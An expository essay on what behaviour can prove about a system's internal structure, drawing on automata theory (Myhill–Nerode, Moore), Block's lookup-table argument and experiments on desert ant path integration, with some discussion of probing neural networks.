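# Inferring the formal structure of cognition from behaviour, in brains and in neural networks

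## What it means to infer a computation from behaviour

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists can only partly observe the inner workings of the systems they study. Behaviour, such as a child naming a number or an ant walking home, is easier to observe. Researchers use the outputs a system gives to its inputs to infer unseen structures inside it, such as maps and counters. They now do the same with artificial neural networks, which are programs that are built from many simple connected units and acquire their abilities through training on examples. Psychologists and philosophers of mind have long asked how much such inferences can establish, and part of the question has exact mathematical answers.

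Simple addition illustrates most of the difficulty of inferring a computation from behaviour. A calculator given 8 + 6 displays 14, and a person asked the same question answers "fourteen". What do they share, apart from the answer?

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim, the functional claim, is that both compute addition: for any two whole numbers, each gives their sum. Even this goes beyond the data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, point out that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions. One example is a + b + k[(a − 8)² + (b − 6)²]. For 8 + 6 the bracket is zero, so the result is 14 whatever the value of k. For 8 + 7, with k = 1, the result is 16. After testing a hundred sums, one can add the product of a hundred such brackets to a + b, and the resulting function agrees with addition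 on those hundred sums and nowhere else. People reject such functions because they are absurdly complicated, but that judgement about simplicity does not come from the data.

A structural claim also describes the states a system passes through. Suppose the person and the calculator each add 8, 6 and 5 by keeping a running total. The claim is then that each system's internal states correspond to the totals, so that adding 6 takes the system from the state for 8 to the state for 14, and adding 5 takes it to the state for 19. A set of states together with the operations on them is a formal structure. It does not specify whether the states are electric charges, patterns of firing neurons or beads on a wire.

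The algorithmic claim, that the system follows a certain procedure with certain parts, is the strongest of the three. The calculator and the person may use very different procedures. Somebody adding 8 and 6 on paper writes down 4 and carries 1. Somebody adding them in their head may move 2 from the 6 to the 8 to make 10, then add the remaining 4, or may just remember that the answer is 14. A calculator that works in binary holds 8 as 1000 and 6 as 0110, and it carries nothing because the two numbers never have a 1 in the same place.

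Much of the dispute over inference from behaviour comes from confusing these claims. A researcher may show that a system gives the right sums, report that "it adds", and later use the same words to mean that it follows the procedure children learn at school. Critics make the opposite mistake when they show that the algorithm has not been identified and conclude that behaviour reveals nothing about the inside. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argued in earlier writings with several collaborators that some elementary psychological phenomena require an addressable read/write memory in the brain, a store from which the system can fetch a value by its location. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* sets out to rebut these writings in part. Their claim is about the brain's parts, so one can reject it and still accept that an ant's nervous system has states that combine as numbers do.

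### Levels, clocks and forgivable errors

The standard vocabulary for these distinctions comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr proposed that one can analyse an information-processing system at three levels, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate with a supermarket cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers (in decimal, binary or perhaps Roman numerals) and the steps it follows to add them, such as starting from the rightmost digits and carrying. The implementational level describes the physical device, which may be a set of gears or a silicon chip.

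The functional claim belongs to Marr's computational level and the algorithmic claim to his algorithmic level. The structural claim does not have its own level. It limits which representations an algorithm could use but does not pick out a single one. For example, 8 and 9 must have different representations in both binary and Roman numerals, and adding 8 and 6 must give 14 in both.

Behaviour leaves so much open because systems with different mechanisms can do the same thing, which is called multiple realisability. *Mind the matter* traces the idea to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the late 1960s, he argued that mental states are functional states, defined by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another, so differently organised brains, or machines, could have the same ones. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*,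 give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Either clock can be used to tell the time, but studying one would not show how the other works.

Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many physical devices can run the same algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues multiply these possibilities to show how many theories may fit one behaviour. Their example is sorting, which many procedures can carry out and which brains, computers or water pipes can physically realise. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) notes that, in brains, different circuits may produce the same behaviour and one circuit may produce different behaviours.

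How well behaviour can distinguish between algorithms depends on what one is allowed to observe. Insertion sort takes items one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted; bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are out of order. Both produce the same sorted list. On ten cards that are already in order, however, insertion sort makes 9 comparisons and the simplest form of bubble sort makes 45, so an observer with a stopwatch may be able to tell them apart. *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021) argues more generally that a well-designed behavioural experiment can constrain theories of mechanism more tightly than many costly neural studies do. That seems right, but timing helps only if one knows something about how long each step takes, which is itself an assumption about the mechanism.

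Errors raise a separate problem, because someone can have a capacity and still fail to show it. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows itself on a particular occasion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who does not follow the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands other people's mistaken beliefs. Her competence may be fine despite her poor performance.

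The distinction is necessary here, but it can be misused. A calculator with an eight-digit display cannot show 99,999,999 + 1, so to say that it adds is to treat this limit as an accident of the display. Any claim that a calculator or nervous system contains the structure of the natural numbers needs a similar idealisation, because the system is finite and the natural numbers never end. Theorists therefore have to decide which failures to excuse, since excusing all of them would let them find any structure in anything, and they would have to conclude that nobody can add if they excused none.

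### Sameness of form

Two sets, each with an operation for combining its elements, have the same structure if there is an isomorphism between them. A mapping h from one set to the other is a homomorphism if h(x combined with y) always equals h(x) combined with h(y). This means that combining two elements and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each element before combining them. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that also pairs the elements one to one, with none left over in either set.

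The hours on a clock face provide an example of an isomorphism. We can combine any two of the hour hand's twelve positions by adding their turns from the top of the dial. Nine o'clock is a turn of 270 degrees and five o'clock is a turn of 150, so together they make 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock. We can combine the numbers 0 to 11 by addition modulo 12, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Nine plus five is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2. If we match twelve o'clock with 0 and every other hour with its own number, the two calculations agree in every case.

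Mapping every whole number to "even" or "odd" is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. It preserves addition because two evens or two odds always add up to an even number, and one of each adds up to an odd number. For example, 8 + 6 becomes even plus even, which is even, and 14 is even. But the mapping merges infinitely many numbers into two values, so nobody can recover 14 from "even". If a system keeps a running total and reports only whether it is odd or even, a light switch that somebody flips at each odd number would always match its reports, so the reports alone can't show which of the two produced them.

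Guest and Martin's clocks have different mechanisms but share a formal structure, because their hour displays go round the same cycle of twelve. The microchip in one of them could count hours without ever starting again, reaching 14 and then 26, and show only the remainder after division by 12. The mapping from its internal counts to the displayed hours would then be a homomorphism that merges 2, 14 and 26. Since the clock would behave the same way at each of these counts, its behaviour could not reveal that they are different internal states. Theorists are therefore interested in the minimal machine, the one with the fewest states that would still behave in the same way.

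Computer scientists define representation in much the same way. In *Computational Abstraction*, a concrete data type represents an abstract one if some homomorphism from the concrete type to the abstract one reaches every abstract element. For example, lists can represent sets, with (a, b), (b, a) and (a, a, b) all representing the set {a, b}.

Some researchers doubt that isomorphism is useful for studying minds. *Towards a category theory approach to analogy* reports the complaint that it is too strict, and describes looser mappings that preserve structure with exceptions. *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* raises the opposite concern, that a patient enough researcher can find some isomorphism between almost any two patterns. The second concern is more serious for anyone who wants to prove something, but it applies most strongly to a mapping fitted afterwards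 to two fixed patterns. It is much harder to find a mapping that keeps preserving the operations for every further input.

Even a good mapping does not determine how to label the states. A slide rule lays one length after another, which adds numbers if the marks are evenly spaced and multiplies them if the marks are logarithmic, since log(ab) = log a + log b. *Computers, meaning, and consciousness* makes a similar argument against the view that a physical process determines by itself which mathematics it computes. A structural claim is compatible with this argument because it concerns the form of the states and operations, given some way of reading the inputs and outputs, and need not say that the states are "really" about sums.

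### The thesis and the objection

Steven Piantadosi and C. R. Gallistel (2024), in *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience*, argue that behaviour can be used to prove claims about the structure of a nervous system. They state conditions under which an ant's ability to determine its distance from its nest would logically imply that its nervous system contains structures isomorphic to the natural numbers, and they extend the result to other behaviours. If the proof is sound, it should hold for any physical system that meets the conditions, including a neural network.

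The main objection is that matching behaviour never shows matching mechanism. Guest and Martin argue that researchers who compare neural networks with brains often write as if they accepted the rule "if the model correlates with human data, then the model does what humans do". They are entitled only to the converse, that if the model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. Concluding from the correlation that the model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin add that researchers do not apply their own rule when the evidence goes against the model. A network can label an image "gibbon" when any person would call it a panda, and researchers generally respond by proposing changes to the network, not by giving up the comparison with humans.

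This is a good criticism of much published work, but it does not apply to a valid deduction. Piantadosi and Gallistel deduce a structure from stated conditions; they do not argue that the ant must work as a model does because it resembles the model. A critic of the proof has to show that real animals do not meet the conditions, or that the deduced structure specifies too little to count as an account of the mechanism.

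A more relaxed view requires no proof. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that brain scientists routinely posit unseen states because those states best explain behaviour, and that positing representations may be justified in the same way. In the same collection, John Krakauer and William Ramsey ask for stricter evidence, such as how later operations in the system use the supposed representation.

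That evidence is hard to get in an animal. But a researcher with access to an artificial network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) can record every unit, change any of them and run the same input again. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the two main tools. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some variable from the network's internal activity. In a causal intervention, researchers alter that activity and check whether the output changes accordingly. Probes alone can mislead, because a powerful probe may learn the task itself and a network may hold information that it never uses. Interventions require the weights, so researchers outside the large AI companies have mostly worked on small models and narrow tasks.

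Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network, only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes still recovered the positions of the pieces from its activity, and when researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Later work found that the network codes each square most simply as "mine" or "yours" rather than as black or white. Either coding can be translated into the other without loss if we know whose turn it is, so a perfect record of legal moves would fit both.

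## A sealed machine: what its inputs and outputs determine

A sealed box with one button and one lamp is about the simplest system on which to try inferring structure from behaviour. The lamp starts on, goes off at the first press, stays off at the second and comes on again at the third. This pattern repeats, so the lamp is on whenever the number of presses is divisible by three. How much can we infer about the inside of the box from this behaviour?

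### Three kinds of history

Computer scientists would model the box as a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, including one in which it starts. Each state has one output. The automaton is deterministic because each combination of state and input leads to only one next state. The box has one input, a press, and two outputs, lamp on and lamp off. We do not know how many states it has.

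We can still sort its histories. A history is the sequence of inputs so far, which for a single button is just the number of presses. Two histories belong to the same class if the lamp will do the same after both, whatever presses follow. One press and four presses belong to the same class. The lamp is off after both, and k more presses bring the totals to 1 + k and 4 + k. These differ by three, so either both are divisible by three or neither is, and the lamp does the same in both cases. One press and two presses belong to different classes. The lamp is off after both, but one more press brings the totals to two and three, and the lamp comes on only in the second case.

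Sorting all the histories this way gives exactly three classes: 0, 3, 6 and so on; 1, 4, 7 and so on; 2, 5, 8 and so on. The lamp has only two settings, so looking at it once cannot distinguish all three classes. The classes combine like the hours on a three-hour clock. For example, a history from the class of 1 followed by one from the class of 2 always gives a history from the class of 0, because 1 + 2 is divisible by three.

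John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that this procedure works for every finite automaton. *Active Learning of Symbolic NetKAT Automata* (Moeller, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for a set of input sequences, such as those after which the lamp is on. A finite automaton can recognise the set if and only if the number of classes is finite. The classes are then the states of the minimal machine, which is unique up to isomorphism.

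The proof begins with two histories in the same class. They stay in the same class after one more press, because if some continuation separated them after the press, the press followed by that continuation would have separated them before it. A press therefore moves whole classes to whole classes, and the classes can serve as the states of a machine. No machine with the same behaviour can have fewer states. A machine that was in the same state after two histories would respond identically to everything that followed, so histories from different classes must leave it in different states. If a machine has exactly as many states as there are classes, it has one state for each class, and its transitions must match those between the classes.

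Some behaviours have infinitely many classes. Suppose a box has a red button and a blue button, and its lamp is on whenever people have pressed both equally often. The box needs a different state for every possible difference between the two counts, so no finite automaton can reproduce its behaviour. An ant's step counter would also need infinitely many states if it had no upper limit.

### Larger boxes

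The box may have more states than its behaviour requires. It would behave the same way if it had six states, numbered 0 to 5, with the lamp on in states 0 and 3 and each press moving it to the next state, or from 5 back to 0. We can map each of these states to its remainder after division by three, so that 0 and 3 go to 0, 1 and 4 go to 1, and 2 and 5 go to 2. Pressing and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then pressing. From state 5, for example, a press leads to state 0, which maps to 0. If we map first, 5 goes to 2, and a press takes the three-state machine from 2 to 0. Each state also has the same lamp setting as the state it maps to. The mapping is therefore a homomorphism from the six-state box onto the minimal machine.

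Every deterministic machine with this behaviour has such a mapping. It sends each state the machine can reach to the class of any history that leads there. The choice of history doesn't matter, because all histories that lead to the same state have the same future and so belong to the same class. The result covers a wheel with nine positions, and also a box that runs through states 0 to 5 once and then repeats 3, 4 and 5. Behaviour gives no information about states that no sequence of presses can reach.

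The three-state structure has to be present as a grouping of the box's states, but it does not have to be a separate part. An engineer could build the six-state box from a two-position switch and a three-position wheel that both move at every press, with the lamp wired to the wheel. In that box the three-state structure is a separate part, the wheel, which could be removed. Another engineer could use one wheel with six teeth and put electrical contacts at two opposite teeth. That box has no three-position part, and its three classes are pairs of opposite teeth. A third engineer could store the state as a binary number from 000 to 101. The classes are then 000 with 011, 001 with 100, and 010 with 101, and no single digit shows which class the box is in.

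Neither of the last two boxes contains a three-way counter, but this doesn't show that the inference failed, because the inference was never about parts. It does, however, predict the effects of causal interventions. Moving the toothed wheel from tooth 1 to tooth 4 will never change the lamp's behaviour, while moving it from tooth 1 to tooth 2 will make the lamp come on one press too early. Such a structural claim is modest, but unlike many claims about what a system "represents", it could turn out to be false.

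All this depends on the machine being deterministic. In a nondeterministic automaton, a state and an input may allow several next states, and the automaton accepts a sequence if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. Two such automata can accept the same sequences, and both have the fewest states needed to do so, yet differ in structure.

### How long to keep pressing

So far we have assumed that we know what the lamp does after every history, but an experimenter knows only what it did after the presses they actually made. In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out what such experiments can establish. One of his findings was that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results in that experiment but would behave differently in a longer one.

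A faulty version of the lamp box shows why. It works normally for a hundred presses and then leaves the lamp off for good. Its first wrong output comes at press 102, when the lamp should come on. Anyone who stopped at a hundred presses would mistake it for the good box. However long the test, a box could still fail after it ends.

Finite experiments can prove that two histories leave a machine in different states. Four readings of the lamp (on, off, off, on) show that the box has at least three states. The first reading differs from the next two, and the state after one press must differ from the state after two, because the following press leaves the lamp off in one case and turns it on in the other. This argument assumes that the box is deterministic and that we have recorded all its inputs, but it assumes nothing about how many states the box has. The claim that two histories are equivalent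 is much harder to support, and behaviour alone can never prove it, because the outputs would have to match for every possible sequence of later inputs.

Moore also showed that identification is possible if we know that the box has at most n states. If two such machines ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 inputs. To prove this, we pool the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, and sort them into two groups by their output. In round k, we then split every group whose members can be told apart by k inputs. Once a round splits nothing, no later round will, so every round before it adds at least one group. There cannot be more groups than states, so the splitting ends after at most 2n − 2 rounds. An experimenter who has tried every sequence of 2n − 2 inputs therefore knows how the box will respond to any sequence. Each trial takes 2n − 1 readings of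 the lamp, including the one before the first press.

Ten presses are enough to determine the behaviour of a one-button box with at most six states. The same argument shows that if a machine with n states and another with m states ever give different outputs, they can be made to do so within n + m − 2 inputs. The faulty box first differs from the three-state machine at press 102, so it needs at least 101 states, and it can be built with exactly 101.

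Longer tests quickly become impractical when there is more than one button. With two buttons and at most ten states, the experimenter has to try 2¹⁸ sequences, or 262,144. With at most twenty states, the number rises to 2³⁸, about 275 billion. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ states, so a device with just 300 bits may have 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. A limit on memory makes identification possible again in principle, but this worst-case guarantee is useless in practice for anything as complicated as a nervous system. Researchers then have to make further assumptions, for instance that the system is much more regular than its size requires.

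To try every sequence from the same initial state, we also need a reset button or a supply of identical boxes. An animal that has learnt something from one trial does not return to its initial state for the next. If some input changes the box irreversibly, we can learn from a single specimen what happens after that input or what happens without it, but not both. Moore's theorem on identifying a single specimen therefore requires that inputs can take the machine from any state to any other.

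Computer scientists have turned the theorem into a practical method for examining closed systems. Moeller and colleagues build on L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that finds the Myhill–Nerode classes one by one. The learner can ask for the output after any input sequence, and it can propose a complete machine and ask whether it is correct. On the lamp box, the learner might first see that the lamp is on after no presses and off after one or two. It might then propose a two-state machine in which the lamp goes off at the first press and stays off. This is wrong, and the learner receives a counterexample: after three presses, the lamp is on. A further press therefore leaves the lamp off after one press but turns it on after two, so the learner assigns one press and two presses to different states and proposes the correct three-state machine.

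Moore showed that no finite test alone can answer the second kind of question, "Is this machine right?", so somebody has to supply the answer or a limit on the number of states. Moeller and colleagues apply the method to computer networks, sending data packets and observing how the network forwards them. They have an independent reason to assume a finite number of states, because engineers keep router programs simple enough to run at full speed. Other researchers have used the same theorem to build tests of transformers, the networks behind language models.

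### Boxes with chance in them

Neither animals nor most laboratory measurements are deterministic. Suppose the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 when the number of presses is divisible by three and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Two histories now belong together if, for every future sequence of presses, they lead to the same probability distribution over what the lamp will do, rather than to the same output. Researchers who study complex systems call these classes causal states, and the unreliable box still has three.

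Even small differences in probability create separate classes. If the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 after multiples of six and 0.8 after the other multiples of three, there are six classes instead of three. An experimenter would need about 200 trials of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If the second probability were 0.89, they would need almost 15,000 of each. No amount of data can show that two probabilities are exactly equal, so Moore's difficulty still applies even when the experimenter tries every continuation.

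A more serious problem arises when chance affects the box's internal states as well as its lamp. Consider a box with no button and two states, A and B, whose lamp may flash once every second. In state A it always flashes, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. In state B it flashes and stays in B half the time; otherwise it skips the flash and returns to A. After a skip, an observer knows the box is in A. The chance that it is in B is 1/2 after one flash, 2/3 after two, and n/(n + 1) after n. Because the box skips only from B, and only half the time, the probability that the next flash will be missing is half the chance that the box is in B. That probability is 0 straight after a skip, 1/4 after one flash, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three, and it continues to change with every further flash.

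This box has infinitely many causal states but only two internal ones. Predicting it as well as possible requires counting the flashes since the last skip, but the box itself contains no counter. The classes describe what a perfect predictor has to remember about the box. Every deterministic machine has to keep track of this information itself and so maps onto its classes by a homomorphism, but this box does neither. Anyone who infers structure from the statistics of behaviour, in an animal or a network, has to rule out on other grounds that the system is like this box. They might show, for example, that its internal changes are close to deterministic.

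The predictor may also have limited memory. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, proves a version of the theorem for such observers. Each observer is modelled as a controller with at most m internal states, which interacts for at most T steps with an environment whose hidden state it observes imperfectly. Two histories of the same length are equivalent if every controller in a chosen family would get the same distribution of later observations after both. Merging equivalent histories gives a model that reproduces everything these controllers could observe. This model has the fewest possible classes of histories and is unique up to isomorphism.

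A smaller family of observers can only produce the same grouping or a coarser one. For example, suppose a lamp is on only when the number of presses is divisible by six, and an observer can look no more than two presses ahead. If the button has been pressed one, two or three times, this observer will only see the lamp off and cannot tell the three histories apart, so the box's six classes shrink to four.

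An observer can be limited by how it chooses actions as well as by its memory. In one of Nixon's examples, an observer with a single internal state can take action A or action B. If it always takes A, or always takes B, it finds no difference between two particular histories. If it tosses a coin each time, it gets a certain observation a quarter of the time after one history and never after the other. An experimenter studying a nervous system is also a limited observer, and the structure they recover depends on the experiments they can run. Nixon's theorem defines that structure precisely for a given set of experiments, but Nixon's exact procedure for finding it takes exponentially longer as T grows.

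### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that seems decisive against any inference from behaviour. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. This view is a refined form of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

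Block's counterexample is a machine that looks up all its replies. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. A large team of programmers could in principle list every such conversation in which one party replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In a simpler version, the programmers store a tree with one reply for each remark the judge might make at each point. The machine answers sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, but any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers, and Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent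 depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's verdict on intelligence is persuasive. The lamp box helps to answer the separate question of whether the table also threatens the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Instead of a wheel, the box could contain a printed strip whose rows, numbered 0 to 100, read "on, off, off, on" and so on, and a pointer that moves down one row at each press. The strip has no part for counting in threes, but its rows fall into three groups (0, 3, 6 and so on; 1, 4, 7 and so on; 2, 5, 8 and so on), and each press moves the pointer from one group to the next. Until the pointer reaches the end, the strip maps onto the three-state machine just as the toothed wheel does.

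The strip has no mechanism that the members of a group share. On the toothed wheel, one contact turns the lamp on at every multiple of six, so removing it changes what happens at all of them, whereas altering row 63 of the strip doesn't affect row 66. People who say that an animal counts, or that a network has learnt a rule, usually mean that it has such a shared mechanism, and the theorem doesn't establish that. Block's example therefore counts against algorithmic claims but not against the structural claim.

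The table would be too big to exist. Block takes an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 such sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute the view he is attacking, because that view is about what intelligence is.

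The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible but replies that a test can still provide statistical proof if we make very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation such a machine could cover. Ordinary speech carries roughly 17 bits of information per second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about every 0.06 seconds. Even if a table filled the universe and stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres wide, it would cover only 37 seconds of talk. Signals also have to travel from the storage to the speaker, which reduces this to 27 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density would cover less than six seconds, and making it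 a thousand times larger would add only 0.6 seconds.

Shieber's reply is good enough for anyone who wants to know what is inside a particular ant or network, since they only need to exclude devices that could exist. Pruss (2024) proposes building this restriction into the Turing test by limiting the machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a person's. This resembles Moore's limit on the number of states, but it also restricts the memory that holds the table. A pointer into a table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰ rows needs only about 5,000 bits, but the contents of the rows will not fit into the universe. To exclude the table, we therefore have to limit the size of the whole device, not just the number of states it can pass through.

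Either limit is a fact about the inside of the system, and Block points out that anyone who adds one has accepted that behaviour alone is not enough. A limit also leaves more than one candidate, because a device that talks sensibly for an hour has to compress the table but could do so in many ways. Block suggests combining a smaller tree with simple conversational tricks, or computing the movements of every particle in a person's body. The second method would need no table, and in his view it would still not be thinking.

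Another reply is that a longer or less predictable test would expose the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Since Block's machine answers everything sensibly for an hour, any difference in behaviour would have to lie outside that hour. A table with gaps is easier to expose. If it covers half of the possible questions, it has a one in 1,024 chance of answering ten chosen at random. But random testing can estimate how often a system fails and cannot show that it never does. A thousand correct answers in a row make it likely that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but the system could still fail on a vast number of inputs.

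Block answers the demand for longer tests by pointing out that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. He grants that without death, boredom and limited memory, people would carry on sensibly, while the table would still run out. But he notes that to set these limits aside, we must first separate a person's language mechanisms from their memory and motivation, which already requires a theory of what is inside.

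We have the same choice with the printed strip. If we treat its end as a limit we can ignore, like the width of a calculator's display, the strip has the three-state structure. If we treat the end as part of its behaviour, so that the lamp stays off once the pointer gets there, the strip behaves exactly like the faulty box that stopped working after a hundred presses. Its minimal machine then has 101 states, one for each row.

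## The desert ant: Piantadosi and Gallistel's argument

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of North Africa, which are flat and nearly bare. A foraging ant leaves the nest, wanders until it finds food and then runs home in an almost straight line, along a route it has never walked. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* puts the longest of these excursions at about 1,200 metres. The nest entrance is often just a small hole in the ground.

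Experimenters moved ants to test whether they see or smell their way home. An ant caught at a feeder and released elsewhere on open ground runs in the direction, and for the distance, that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searches around the spot where the nest should be. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) recall, in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, that an ant carried from the feeder straight to its nest entrance does not go in, despite the nest's smell and the nestmates rushing in and out, but hurries away in the feeder-to-nest direction. Its reckoning resets to zero only when it is inside the nest, whether it walked in or someone forced it in.

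Biologists call this ability path integration, or dead reckoning. As it walks, the ant updates its home vector, a record of the direction and distance to the nest. It judges direction mainly from the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

### Stilts and stumps

For a long time nobody knew how the ant measures distance. Ants carrying food judge distance as well as ants carrying nothing, which suggests that they don't measure it by the energy they spend. They also seem to make little use of the movement of the ground beneath their eyes, though bees judge distance by what they see passing in flight. *Walking on inclines* puts the contribution of that cue in ants at less than 10 per cent. The psychologist Henri Piéron suggested in 1904 that ants keep track of their steps, and biologists tested this in 2006.

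The biologists trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder and caught them there. They lengthened some ants' legs by gluing pig bristles to them and shortened others' by cutting them off halfway down the tibia. Each ant, with a piece of food in its jaws, then walked home along a parallel channel with no nest, and the biologists noted where it started running back and forth in search of the entrance. With 25 ants in each group, the median distance from the release point to where the search began was 10.20 metres for ants with normal legs, 15.30 metres for ants on stilts and 5.75 metres for ants on stumps.

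The biologists returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. The ants had now also walked out on their altered legs, and they searched at about the right distance, 10.55 metres on stilts and 10.25 on stumps. Timing cannot explain these results. Normal ants walked at 0.31 metres per second, so the outward trip took them about 32 seconds. Ants on stilts walked at 0.29 metres per second and would have covered only 9.4 metres in that time.

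The fit is not perfect. Films of other ants showed average strides of 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. From these averages alone, the same number of strides should have taken the ants on stilts 11.6 metres and the ants on stumps 6.7. The biologists accounted for the discrepancy on stilts by assuming a walking speed of 0.48 metres per second, which is not very convincing because it is well above the average they had measured. A fuller analysis a year later compared strides at equal stepping rates and found better agreement.

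Ants probably register more than the number of their steps. They take longer strides when they run faster, so a step count alone would be an unreliable measure of distance, and *Walking on inclines* concludes that they must combine the number of steps with stride length. *Two distance memories in desert ants* treats visual flow as a second odometer with its own memory. The biologists who ran the stilts experiment thought it unlikely that ants literally count.

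### From strides to numbers

*Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* argues that the ant's internal states have a structure isomorphic to the natural numbers. This claim is only about the form of those states, so whether the ant literally counts matters less to the argument than one might expect. The derivation below is a reconstruction from automata theory, not Piantadosi and Gallistel's own proof.

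Suppose an ant walks straight out along a channel, turns round and always starts its search after exactly as many strides as it took on the way out. It will start searching after 300 strides back if it walked out 300, and after 301 if it walked out 301. If its nervous system were in the same state at the end of both outward walks, it would do the same thing from then on, so the two states must differ. The same reasoning applies to any two walks of different lengths.

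We can group the ant's possible states by the length of the walk that leads to them. One more stride outward always takes the ant from the group for 300 to the group for 301. Every group has exactly one successor, no two groups share a successor, the first group is not the successor of any group, and we can reach every group by starting at the first and repeatedly moving to the next. The mathematician Richard Dedekind characterised the natural numbers in this way in 1888 and proved that all structures of this kind are isomorphic. Taking one walk after another corresponds to addition, since a walk of 300 strides followed by one of 200 leaves the ant in the group for 500.

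This is the Myhill–Nerode argument applied to walking instead of button presses, and it needs similar conditions. The ant must be deterministic and must succeed at every distance, however long. Its success must also depend on its internal state. An ant that trailed a thread from the nest could follow it home without any record of distance, which is why the displacement experiments matter. The conclusion is about groups of states. An ant 300 strides from home may be hungry or full, hot or cool, and all these states belong to the same group.

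On open ground the ant can walk in any direction. A stride east and a stride north lead to the same place in either order, and a stride west undoes a stride east. An ant that always searches in the right place must behave the same way after two walks if they end at the same point, and differently if they don't. So its groups of states correspond to positions relative to the nest, and each stride adds a small displacement to the current position. Piantadosi and Gallistel therefore infer structures isomorphic to two-dimensional coordinates under addition.

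Even an ant that could only point towards its nest would need both coordinates. Suppose one ant is 10 metres north of the nest and another is 100 metres north, so both should point south. If each walks 10 metres east, the first should then point south-west, while the second should still point almost due south. The ants must therefore have been in different states before they walked east, even though they were pointing the same way.

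Voegeli and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that real ants combine displacements like this. They trained ants to visit two feeders at the ends of separate channels 45 degrees apart, with A 4.5 metres from the nest and B 5.7 metres from it. The feeders were 4.1 metres apart, and no ant had ever walked from one to the other. When a trained ant next arrived at A, it found no food and a new channel running past A in both directions. Of 60 ants, 40 first turned back on the side where B would have been. If the ants had been guessing, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. Of 17 control ants that knew only feeder A, 8 searched first to the left and 9 to the right.

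The ants' mistakes are even more informative. An ant in a channel sees only a strip of sky, which distorts its compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. From earlier measurements of this distortion, Voegeli and colleagues calculated that the ants should place B between 2.3 and 5.7 metres from A. The ants searched too near when they were predicted to underestimate the distance and too far when they were predicted to overestimate it, as one would expect if they were subtracting one stored vector from another.

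Piantadosi and Gallistel extend their result to arbitrary behaviours, including the processing of strings of symbols. They look for the simplest description of a system that predicts its behaviour as well as possible. For the ant in the channel, a description that recorded only whether the number of strides was odd or even would be simpler, but it would no longer predict where the ant searches. A description of every neuron would be far more complicated and would predict this no better. The groups of states meet both criteria, because merging any two groups would lose a prediction and splitting one would add none.

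### What the states are about

Gallistel had linked representation to structure well before 2024. In *Memory and the Computational Brain*, he and Adam King defined representation as a functioning homomorphism between the brain and the world. Brooke-Wilson (2019), who calls this a "functional" homomorphism in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, explains that the mapping from features of the environment to brain states must also arise causally, for instance through the senses. The relations among the brain states must be causal or constitutive.

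Walking changes the ant's internal record, and two successive changes combine in the same way as the two displacements. The ant then uses the result to run home. A mapping that a mathematician drew up afterwards between the ant's neurons and a map of Tunisia would not qualify, because the ant's movements would not produce it and the ant could not use it.

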